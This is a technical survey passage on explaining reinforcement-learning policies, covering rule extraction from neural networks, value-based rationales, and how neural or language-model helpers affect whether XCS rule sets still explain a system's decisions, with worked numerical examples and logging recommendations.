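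An engineer can detect this by changing one input at a time. If the network switches plans when the queue shortens at eight o'clock and the student doesn't, they depend on different inputs. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) applies a stricter version of this test to neural models that make predictions from tables of data. A simple rule must reach a kappa of at least 0.8, have accuracy and probabilities similar to the model's, and still match the model after an intervention that preserves only the components the rule names. A rule that fails this last test may still predict well, but it leaves out something the model relies on.

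Rules extracted from a network go out of date as the network keeps learning. At the rate of change that Schaul and colleagues measured late in a DQN's training, rules that copied the network perfectly would have a fidelity of only about 95% after one more update to the network.

Extracted rules that describe a network imperfectly can still help engineers find its faults. *ORCAID* (2026) extracts rules from networks with continuous actions, such as how hard to push, and then mirrors them, so a rule for a robot leaning left becomes one for leaning right. A program makes the network follow the mirrored rule in the matching situations, and if the reward rises, the network has a weakness there. This test doesn't depend on the extracted rules being faithful to the network, because the reward shows whether following the mirrored rule helps.

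### SILVER and the meaning of features

SILVER, which Li, Siddique and Cao introduced in 2025, combines distillation with Shapley values, the attribution method described earlier. It originally handled simple tasks with two actions. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2026) extended it to two Atari games, Ms. Pac-Man (nine actions) and Road Runner (18 actions).

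The method compresses the screen into 16 numbers and calculates how much each one contributed to the network's choice. It sorts these lists of contributions into as many clusters as there are actions. For each pair of clusters, it looks for a recorded state about equally far from both centres and labels it with the action the network would take there. There are 36 pairs for nine actions and 153 for 18. The method then fits a decision tree or a regression formula to these labelled states.

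Thirty-six examples are very few for describing a policy with nine actions. The clusters also needn't correspond to actions, so the network isn't necessarily undecided about a state halfway between two clusters. The linear version also treats the action numbers as quantities. In one worked example, the formula gives 6.37, which the program rounds down to action 6, even though the numbers are only labels and action 6 needn't lie between actions 5 and 7 in any useful way.

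The results show that a student can play well without explaining its network well, and the reverse. A logistic regression for one Ms. Pac-Man network had a fidelity of 82.9% but played badly. A tree for one Road Runner network had a fidelity of only 54.7%, yet slightly outscored the network. The regression is the better explanation, but it is still not very reliable because it is wrong about 17% of its network's decisions.

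Readers also can't tell what the trees are testing. One path in Ms. Pac-Man leads to action 7 if feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, feature 4 is at most 2,304.729 and feature 2 is at most 6,694.608. Qian and Zhao acknowledge that the features have no clear meaning. They also asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to work out actions from a tree, but they scored the answers against the tree's output, so the test measured whether people could follow the tree, not whether they understood the network.

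*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) presents a successor that drops the boundary states. It fits its student models to all the states the network visits over 1,000 episodes, and uses Shapley values only to describe the result. These are the right states for a commentary, since the network acts in them. The features are still the same 16 unnamed numbers. One of the Ms. Pac-Man networks always took the same action in the recorded episodes, so a tree with a single leaf would have had perfect fidelity on those episodes.

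### Exanna's rationales

*Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) presents Exanna, in which a learner chooses an agent's actions and a separate rule base is used to explain them. The simulated agents decide whether to wear a mask during a pandemic and justify the decision to others. An agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value and sometimes a random one. An XCS then finds the rules that match the situation and specify the chosen action, and combines them into a rationale. The rationale omits private facts unless they relate to something that the agent or the observer values, such as health or freedom. The observer adds the stated facts to its own beliefs, applies its own rules, and accepts the rationale if they lead to the same action.

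Tzeng and colleagues compared Exanna with agents that shared either all their information or all the rules behind a decision. Observers accepted 60% of Exanna's rationales, compared with 58% for each alternative. Exanna's agents also earned higher payoffs, kept more information private and departed somewhat more often from their own goals. The experiments don't show that the rationales are faithful, because none of these measurements compares a rationale with what determined the Q-learner's actions.

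There are reasons to doubt that rules extracted from a network explain it. The paper's appendix gives an example with four matching rules. Two apply when the risk is low, one for wearing a mask and one for going without. The other two cover the same two actions when the other person cares about health. The rationale therefore lists low risk and a health-conscious companion whichever action the Q-learner chooses. Even a random action receives a rationale. XCS also keeps rules that accurately predict a bad payoff, and the procedure selects rules by condition and action alone, so a rationale may include a rule that predicts a bad payoff for the chosen action.

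The privacy filter is designed to leave some rationales incomplete. In the paper's example, a woman avoids masks partly because they give her eczema, but tells her colleague only that the surroundings are safe. This reason is true and considerate, and her colleague accepts it.

The paper leaves some doubt about how separate the two learners are. Tzeng and colleagues call Q a "rule-value function" in their pseudo-code and mention keeping the rules for decision making. If Q uses the same rules, the rationales may be closer to the real reasons for the decisions. Schönberner and colleagues read the system as a Q-learner with an XCS alongside it, and note that the paper doesn't specify whether the Q-learner is a DQN. Tzeng and colleagues list making rationales part of the decision as future work, which suggests that the system currently produces them after the decision.

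*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) studies driving models that write out their reasoning before they act, and counts that reasoning as faithful only if it helps cause the action. A rationale that Exanna produces after the choice can't meet that standard, but it could still name the facts to which the Q-learner responded. To help find out, researchers could count how often the XCS would have chosen the same action by itself, and they could change a fact that the rationale cites. For example, if an agent says it isn't wearing a mask because there is no risk, but the Q-learner still chooses no mask when the risk is high, the lack of risk didn't determine the choice.

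## Can a neural network serve as a second knowledge base while the rules still explain the system?

Rules that only describe a network's decisions can be wrong about them. An engineer can instead let the rules make the decisions and use a network to help the rule-based learner. The network is then an auxiliary knowledge base, a second store of learned knowledge that the learner can use. Whether the rules still explain the system depends on where the network's output enters the XCS cycle and how long its influence lasts.

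### What researchers have proposed and what they have tested

Reichhuber and Tomforde (2022), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, proposed training a network alongside an XCS population and updating it with every payoff. Given a situation, the network would return either the best action or an estimated payoff for each action. They prefer XCS as the main learner because people can't interpret such a network, but they suggest that the network could help XCS create and manage its rules. They argue that XCS needs this help because covering is purely reactive and doesn't use what the rest of the population contains.

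In their agenda, published later that year, Christensen and Tomforde ask twice how to combine covering with knowledge held in deep networks, but leave open whether the network would supply a new rule's payoff, condition, action or all three. Beyond readable rules, they want the system to detect causes and turn them into explanations that its users understand. Both papers are research plans without experiments.

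Connor Schönberner, also at Kiel University, has since run the experiments with neural rules, compressed images and fixed targets described earlier. Schönberner and colleagues summarise these experiments in their survey. None of the experiments uses a separate network to estimate payoffs for use by the rules, so this line of work hasn't yet tested the central proposal of 2022.

### A second store without a network

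Stein, Rauh and colleagues (2016) introduced the closest tested precedent in *Augmenting the algorithmic structure of XCS by means of interpolation*. Their interpolation component estimates an unknown value from known values nearby. In one version, it stores past experiences separately from the rules, and XCS uses the values interpolated from them when it chooses an action from the prediction array.

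Stein, Eymüller and colleagues (2016), in *Interpolation-based classifier generation in XCSF*, point out two drawbacks of this version. It can estimate an action or a payoff for the whole system, but not the attributes of an individual rule. The system also has to learn in two places, the rules and the stored experiences. They therefore tested a version that uses the existing rules as its data points. When no rule matches a situation, it creates one as follows:

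1. Measure the distance $d$ from the situation to the centre of each existing rule's box.
2. Ignore rules outside the radius $R = \frac{D}{2}\sqrt{N_w/N}$. $D$ is the largest distance between data points, $N$ is the number of data points, and $N_w$ is the desired number of neighbours, here 19.
3. Give each remaining rule the weight $W = \left(\frac{R-d}{R\,d}\right)^2$.
4. Average the neighbours' values with these weights, and use the results as the new rule's starting values. The condition is still a box of random size around the situation.

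The radius shrinks as the population grows, from a quarter of $D$ with 76 rules to a twentieth with 1,900. Suppose the radius is 4 and a new rule has two neighbours, at distances of 1 and 2. Their weights are 0.5625 and 0.0625, so the nearer one gets 90% of the total weight. If the nearer rule predicts a payoff of 40 and the other 60, the new rule starts at 42.

Interpolation also sets the starting fitness and experience of rules that the genetic algorithm breeds. It averages over all the rules in the match set, whereas XCSF normally uses only the two parents.

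Stein and colleagues compared this system with standard XCSF on three mathematical functions, one of them in two sizes. Each of the 30 runs had 200,000 learning steps, and the table gives averages over all of training. The first function has values up to 100, while the others range from 0 to 1.

| Function | Inputs | Error: standard | Error: interpolation | Rules: standard | Rules: interpolation |
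|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root mean square | 6 | 0.669 | 0.539 | 1,677 | 1,548 |
| Styblinski-Tang | 3 | 0.0260 | 0.0223 | 3,251 | 2,766 |
| Styblinski-Tang | 6 | 0.0699 | 0.0683 | 18,201 | 14,805 |
| Eggholder | 2 | 0.0553 | 0.0491 | 2,955 | 2,541 |

Interpolation in covering gave better starting values, which lowered the error, mainly early in training, but hardly changed the number of rules. Interpolation in the genetic algorithm cut the number of rules by 10% to 19%, but when used alone, it slightly raised the error on two of the four problems.

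The error fell by 20% on the first function, the only one where XCSF reached its target, but by only 2% on the six-input Styblinski-Tang function. Stein and colleagues conclude that interpolation helps more where XCSF already learns well. If so, a second store may do little for a rule learner on tasks it can't handle. These were also supervised problems with a single dummy action, so the results don't show how interpolated advice affects a choice between actions. Stein (2019) transferred parts of the approach to traffic-light control in a doctoral thesis, *Interpolation-Assisted Evolutionary Rule-Based Machine Learning*.

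### Replacing interpolation with a network

A network could avoid some of the limits of interpolation. Reichhuber and Tomforde object that interpolation assumes the best action changes gradually from one situation to the next. A network can learn abrupt changes. It can also learn that some inputs hardly matter, whereas the distance between box centres counts every input.

But an engineer can trace the interpolated 42 to two rules, which contributed 90% and 10%. If a network had supplied the 42, the engineer would have to trace it through all of the network's weights. An interpolated payoff always lies between the lowest and highest payoffs of its neighbours, here 40 and 60, whereas a network could return 80 in a region where no action has earned more than 60.

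With a network, the system would also be learning in two places again. Each payoff would update both the rules and the network, but at different speeds, so their predictions could differ for a long time after traffic patterns change. The tested version of interpolation avoids this problem because it takes its values from the current rules.

### Taking the network away

The rules still explain a system that learned with a network's help if they meet two conditions. First, when the network is removed after learning, the rules must choose the same action in a given situation as the system did with the network. Second, their records must justify that choice, meaning that their payoff estimates come from payoffs the system actually received. The second condition is necessary because a rule may contain an estimate copied from the network, which can let it reproduce an action before the system has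 tried it.

The test concerns why the system took an action, not how a rule came to exist. XCS itself creates rules through random covering and mutation, but operators justify a signal plan by the rule's record since it was created. A rule proposed by a network can build up the same kind of record, and after a hundred real payoffs an operator can explain its predictions without mentioning the network. However, explaining why the system has a rule for plan 3 but none for plan 4 may require mentioning the network, because that depends on how the rules were created.

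Removing the network after learning is also different from training a second system without it. If the second system learned other rules and acted differently, that would show that the network influenced learning, but the first system's rules could still explain its actions.

An adaptive system may never finish learning, so engineers would have to run the test repeatedly on saved copies. Alternatively, each time the system makes a decision, it could also compute what the rules alone would have chosen. If it explores at random, both calculations need the same random draw, or chance differences will look like the network's influence.

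### Starting values for new rules

The simplest use of a network in covering is to estimate a new rule's payoff. Suppose it supplies a starting value of 80, and the action then earns 50 every time. With a learning rate of $\beta$, the starting value's remaining weight after $n$ updates is

$$(1-\beta)^n.$$

At a learning rate of 0.2, this is $0.8^{10}$, or 10.7%, after ten updates. The prediction is then 50 + 0.107 × 30 = 53.2. With the initial averaging that XCS commonly uses, the first payoff replaces the starting value, so the prediction is 50 after one update.

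By then, the estimate of 80 may already have affected the system's behaviour. If another action has an estimate of 60 and the system chooses greedily, the new rule's higher estimate makes it try the untested action. With initial averaging, the system goes back to the better action after one low payoff. Without averaging, the new rule's estimate falls to 74, 69.2, 65.4, 62.3 and 59.8, so the system takes the worse action five times.

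A starting value that is too low can last much longer. If the network supplies 20 for an action that would earn 70, a greedy system keeps choosing the alternative worth 60. The untried action's rule receives no payoffs, so the 20 keeps its full weight indefinitely. That weight falls to 10.7% only if something, usually exploration, makes the system try the action ten times.

In tasks that take several actions, a starting value can also spread to other rules before it fades. While the new rule predicts 80, the target for the move that leads to it can be 0.95 × 80 = 76, even without an immediate reward. If a rule for that earlier move predicts 50, one update raises its prediction to 55.2. The increase remains until later payoffs correct it, even if the new rule no longer predicts 80.

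Stein and colleagues' interpolation copies the neighbours' experience count as well as their other values. A new rule can therefore start with a count of 40, although it has never received a payoff. In an ordinary XCS, this would make an untested rule look well tested and switch off the initial averaging, which applies only to rules with few updates. A system that takes starting values from a network should set the count to zero.

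With that precaution, rules with many real updates normally pass both parts of the removal test. A rule with few or no real updates may fail the second part, and readers can identify such rules by their update counts.

### Conditions and actions for new rules

The system could also use a network to set the range where a new rule applies. For example, it could start from the current queue of 30 cars and widen the interval as long as the network's estimate for the chosen signal plan stays within 5 units of its estimate at 30 cars. If that holds from 22 to 41 cars, the rule's condition is "between 22 and 41 cars". A reader can then check whether the rule matches without using the network.

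The reader can't tell why the border is at 41, but covering normally places borders at random, so the reader loses little. The error estimate will gradually show whether the interval was too wide, if the system visits all parts of it often enough.

Letting the network choose the new rule's action is riskier. If covering creates a rule only for the action the network rates highest, the match set contains a single action, and XCS selects it because there is no alternative. The rules reproduce the action after the network is gone, but they contain no evidence that it was better than other actions. *Efficient Use of heuristics for accelerating XCS-based Policy Learning in Markov Games* (2020) describes a version of XCS in which covering runs whenever the match set has fewer than a minimum number of different actions. Setting this minimum to the total number of actions helps because it forces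 the system to keep a rule for each one.

In two of the older approaches that Reichhuber and Tomforde review, outside knowledge helps create rules but doesn't make decisions. In one, the genetic algorithm runs only in a simulator, and a rule joins the live population only after testing there. In the other, human experts supply heuristics that guide the creation of rules. Schönberner and colleagues describe a more recent study in which Novak and co-workers added rules found by a separate data-mining method to the initial XCS population. This sometimes improved performance, but Novak and co-workers simplified the reward and treated attributes of the data as actions, so the result may not carry over to ordinary XCS.

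A neural network could replace the simulator and use much less computation. But the rules would lose a safeguard, because the network predicts from past data and doesn't test the rule on a model of the road.

### Invented experiences

A network could extend experience replay by supplying payoffs for actions the system has never tried, which would give rare situations more weight. Its influence would then last as long as the invented experiences continue.

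Suppose an action earns 50 but the network estimates 80, and the system makes four updates with that invented payoff for each update with a real one. At a learning rate of 0.2, the rule's prediction settles at around 74. It is about 76 just before each real payoff, so it is wrong by 26 each time. But the prediction is close to the four invented payoffs, so the rule's error estimate averages only about 10. The rule therefore looks much more accurate than it is, and its update count is five times too high.

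The rules still contain the 74 after the network is removed and may choose the same action, so they pass the first part of the removal test. They fail the second part because most of the experiences behind the number were invented. To prevent this, the system can count real and invented updates separately and calculate the error estimate from real payoffs alone. If it stops inventing experiences, ten real updates reduce the network's share of the prediction to 10.7%, just as they would for a starting value.

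A replay store of real experiences is easier to defend because an engineer can look up each entry and see what happened, but it takes up memory that the rules could use. Schönberner and colleagues describe XCS-DER, a system by Surhonne and co-workers that gives the replay store whatever part of a fixed memory budget the rules aren't using. On single-decision tasks, it seemed to learn more efficiently than XCS with no replay or with a fixed-size replay store.

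### Advice on actions

The first version of the interpolation component used its stored experiences to influence the choice of action. A network could do the same by mixing its estimates with those of the rules:

$$\text{estimate} = (1-w) \times \text{rules} + w \times \text{network}.$$

Suppose the rules estimate 47.5 for action A and 36.2 for action B, while the network estimates 30 and 60. The combined estimates are

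$$A = 47.5 - 17.5w, \qquad B = 36.2 + 23.8w.$$

The scores of A and B are equal when $w$ = 11.3 / 41.3, or about 0.27. At a weight of 0.2, A leads by 44.0 to 41.0, and a person can justify the choice from the rules alone. At 0.3, B leads by 43.3 to 42.3. The system would choose A without the network, so a person cannot reproduce or justify the choice of B from the rules alone.

The same calculation works for any pair of actions. If the rules prefer A by a margin of $g_R$ and the network prefers B by $g_N$, the choice changes at

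$$w^* = \frac{g_R}{g_R + g_N}.$$

If the network scored B higher by 300 instead of 30, a weight of 0.04 would be enough to change the decision. A network with a small weight can therefore still have a large influence.

The threshold applies only when the system chooses greedily. With the roulette-wheel selection that Christensen and Tomforde describe, the network changes the odds at any weight. At a weight of 0.2, A's chance of selection falls from 57% to 52%, so with the same random draws the network changes about one choice in 20 in this situation.

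The network's advice can become unnecessary as the rules learn from the actions it causes. Suppose the network causes the system to choose B, which earns 55. If the rules' combined estimate for B moves a fifth of the way towards each payoff, it passes 47.5 after five payoffs. The rules then rank B above A too, and the decision passes the removal test from then on. But if B earns only 36, the rules continue to rank A higher, and the network overrides them until it corrects its own estimate.

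This limits what permanent advice can achieve. If the rules can learn what the network has learned, they eventually need no advice. If they can't, perhaps because the pattern would take thousands of boxes to describe, the network can improve performance only by changing decisions in ways the rules don't support. An engineer could avoid this conflict by using the network only to select which actions to explore and the rules to make all other decisions. The explanation for an exploratory action would then be that the network selected it as a trial.

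The second knowledge base can also be an ontology, a formal description of the concepts in a domain and how they are related. *Towards a neurosymbolic approach based on Anticipatory Learning Classifier Systems and Ontologies* (Orhand and Ayadi, 2025) uses one to guide a rule learner. According to Schönberner and colleagues, the ontology can be used to reject dangerous actions and encourage exploration of situations the learner has seldom visited. So far, the approach has two illustrated examples, both in mazes.

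Removing the ontology could allow a dangerous action, so this system can also fail the removal test. The failure matters less here because people can read both stores. The system can print the action the rule preferred and the ontology statement that ruled it out. Reichhuber and Tomforde suggest another readable store, a reserve of deleted rules that the system could restore when old conditions return. Restored rules would compete like any others, and people could inspect their former records.

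### When no rule matches

A network could choose the action whenever the match set is empty. No rule supports such a decision, so it fails the removal test by definition. If covering immediately turns the network's choice into a rule, the system can print that rule as an explanation, but the rule's payoff prediction is still the network's guess.

If the rules and the network have learned from the same experiences, a situation that no rule covers is often new to the network too, so the network has sole control when it is furthest from its training data. It may still generalise better than a random rule, and it would be more useful if it had trained on data from elsewhere, such as a simulator or a similar junction.

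One of the older systems in Reichhuber and Tomforde's review has a more transparent fallback. When no rule matches a situation, it copies the rule with the nearest condition and widens the copy's condition to fit. An operator can see, for example, that no rule matched 65 waiting cars and that the system used a widened copy of its rule for 50 to 60, even if the operator disagrees with that choice.

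### Rules that only a language model can apply

Replacing a numerical network with a large language model makes the rules easier to read but raises the question of who interprets them. In ROIL, whose rules are written in natural language, the language model that helps with matching also improves the rules by adjusting prompts so that the system imitates examples of good behaviour. ROIL did better than ReAct, an established way of using language models for text-based interactive tasks. Schönberner and colleagues report that ROIL's basic version uses no conventional evolutionary search and adding a simple one has brought no improvement so far.

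ROIL's normal matching process needs the language model, so the rules can't reproduce an action by themselves. To adapt the removal test, engineers could give the same rules and situations to human readers or a different language model, then count how often they select the same rules and reach the same action as the original model.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RLIE*, provide evidence that it also matters who combines the rules. They used six text-classification tasks, such as telling fake hotel reviews from genuine ones. A language model writes up to ten rules and judges each of them separately for every text. The judgement $z_j$ is 1 if rule $j$ favours one class, −1 if it favours the other, and 0 if it doesn't apply. An ordinary logistic regression then calculates the probability of the first class:

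$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_j \beta_j z_j)}}.$$

Suppose three rules have weights of 1.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the constant $b$ is 0, and the judgements are 1, −1 and 0. The weighted sum is 0.7, which gives a probability of 67%. A reader can check this with a calculator and see that the first rule outweighed the second.

Yang and colleagues compared this method with giving the language model all the rules and letting it decide. Across three language models and six tasks, the regression was more accurate in 16 of 18 comparisons, equal in one and 0.1 percentage points worse in the other. On the hotel reviews, DeepSeek-V3.2 classified 65.7% correctly when it combined the rules itself, while the regression classified 70.9% correctly. Showing the language models the learned weights along with the rules reduced their accuracy in 12 of the 18 cases.

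These tasks have no sequences of actions or payoffs, but the division of labour would also suit a system like XCS. The language model would judge each condition, and the system would choose the action using the usual fitness-weighted average. Readers could then check everything except the judgements, which the system could store for them to inspect.

*RIMRULE* (2026) stores each rule in both natural language and a structured symbolic form. Rules learned from one language model can improve others, so the knowledge in the rules isn't tied to one model. But two models could both score better with a rule while applying it in different cases, so engineers would still need to compare when each model applies it.

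### What the system should record

The tests above are possible only if the system records, while it runs, which numbers came from a network and which choices the network changed. A list of the final rules isn't enough because it doesn't include this information.

| Record | What an engineer can find out |
|---|---|
| For each decision, the rules' estimates, the network's estimates and its weight | Whether the rules alone would have chosen the same action |
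| The exploration method and random draw | Whether the action was a deliberate trial |
| For each rule, its origin, parents and starting values | How the rule came to exist |
| Separate counts of real and invented updates | How much real evidence supports the prediction |
| The version of the network that supplied each value | Which rules to check after someone finds a fault in the network |
| Each judgement by a language model | Why a natural-language rule matched |

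The most useful summary is the share of decisions that the network changed, which the system calculates by comparing each action with the one the rules would have chosen at the same moment. As with fidelity, an overall average can hide the important cases. Suppose the network changes 300 of 10,000 decisions, or 3%. If 240 of these changes are among the 400 decisions made in heavy congestion, the network changes 60% of the decisions in those conditions. The report should give separate figures for rare and dangerous situations.

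Even if the network changed none of 3,000 decisions, the true rate of changes could be as high as about 0.1% at the usual 95% confidence level, assuming the decisions were independent. Successive traffic decisions are similar, so the real uncertainty is greater.

This share covers only direct advice, but a network that supplies starting values or invented experiences can have a large influence without overruling the rules. The report should also state how many decisions relied on rules with few real updates, and how many were made in situations that no rule matched.

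Recording the threshold $w^*$ is also useful. With several actions, the system calculates it for every action that the network ranks above the rules' choice and keeps the lowest value. Before raising the network's weight from 0.1 to 0.2, an engineer can then count how many logged decisions would change. The count applies only to the logged situations, because different actions would lead to different situations later.

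The explanation of a single decision should mention the network whenever it made a difference. In the earlier example with a weight of 0.4, an accurate message would be: "Action B was chosen. The rules alone favoured A, by 47.5 to 36.2. The network estimated 30 for A and 60 for B, which changed the choice." An operator can then see that the decision depended on the network's estimates, and that reading more rules won't explain the estimate of 60 for B.
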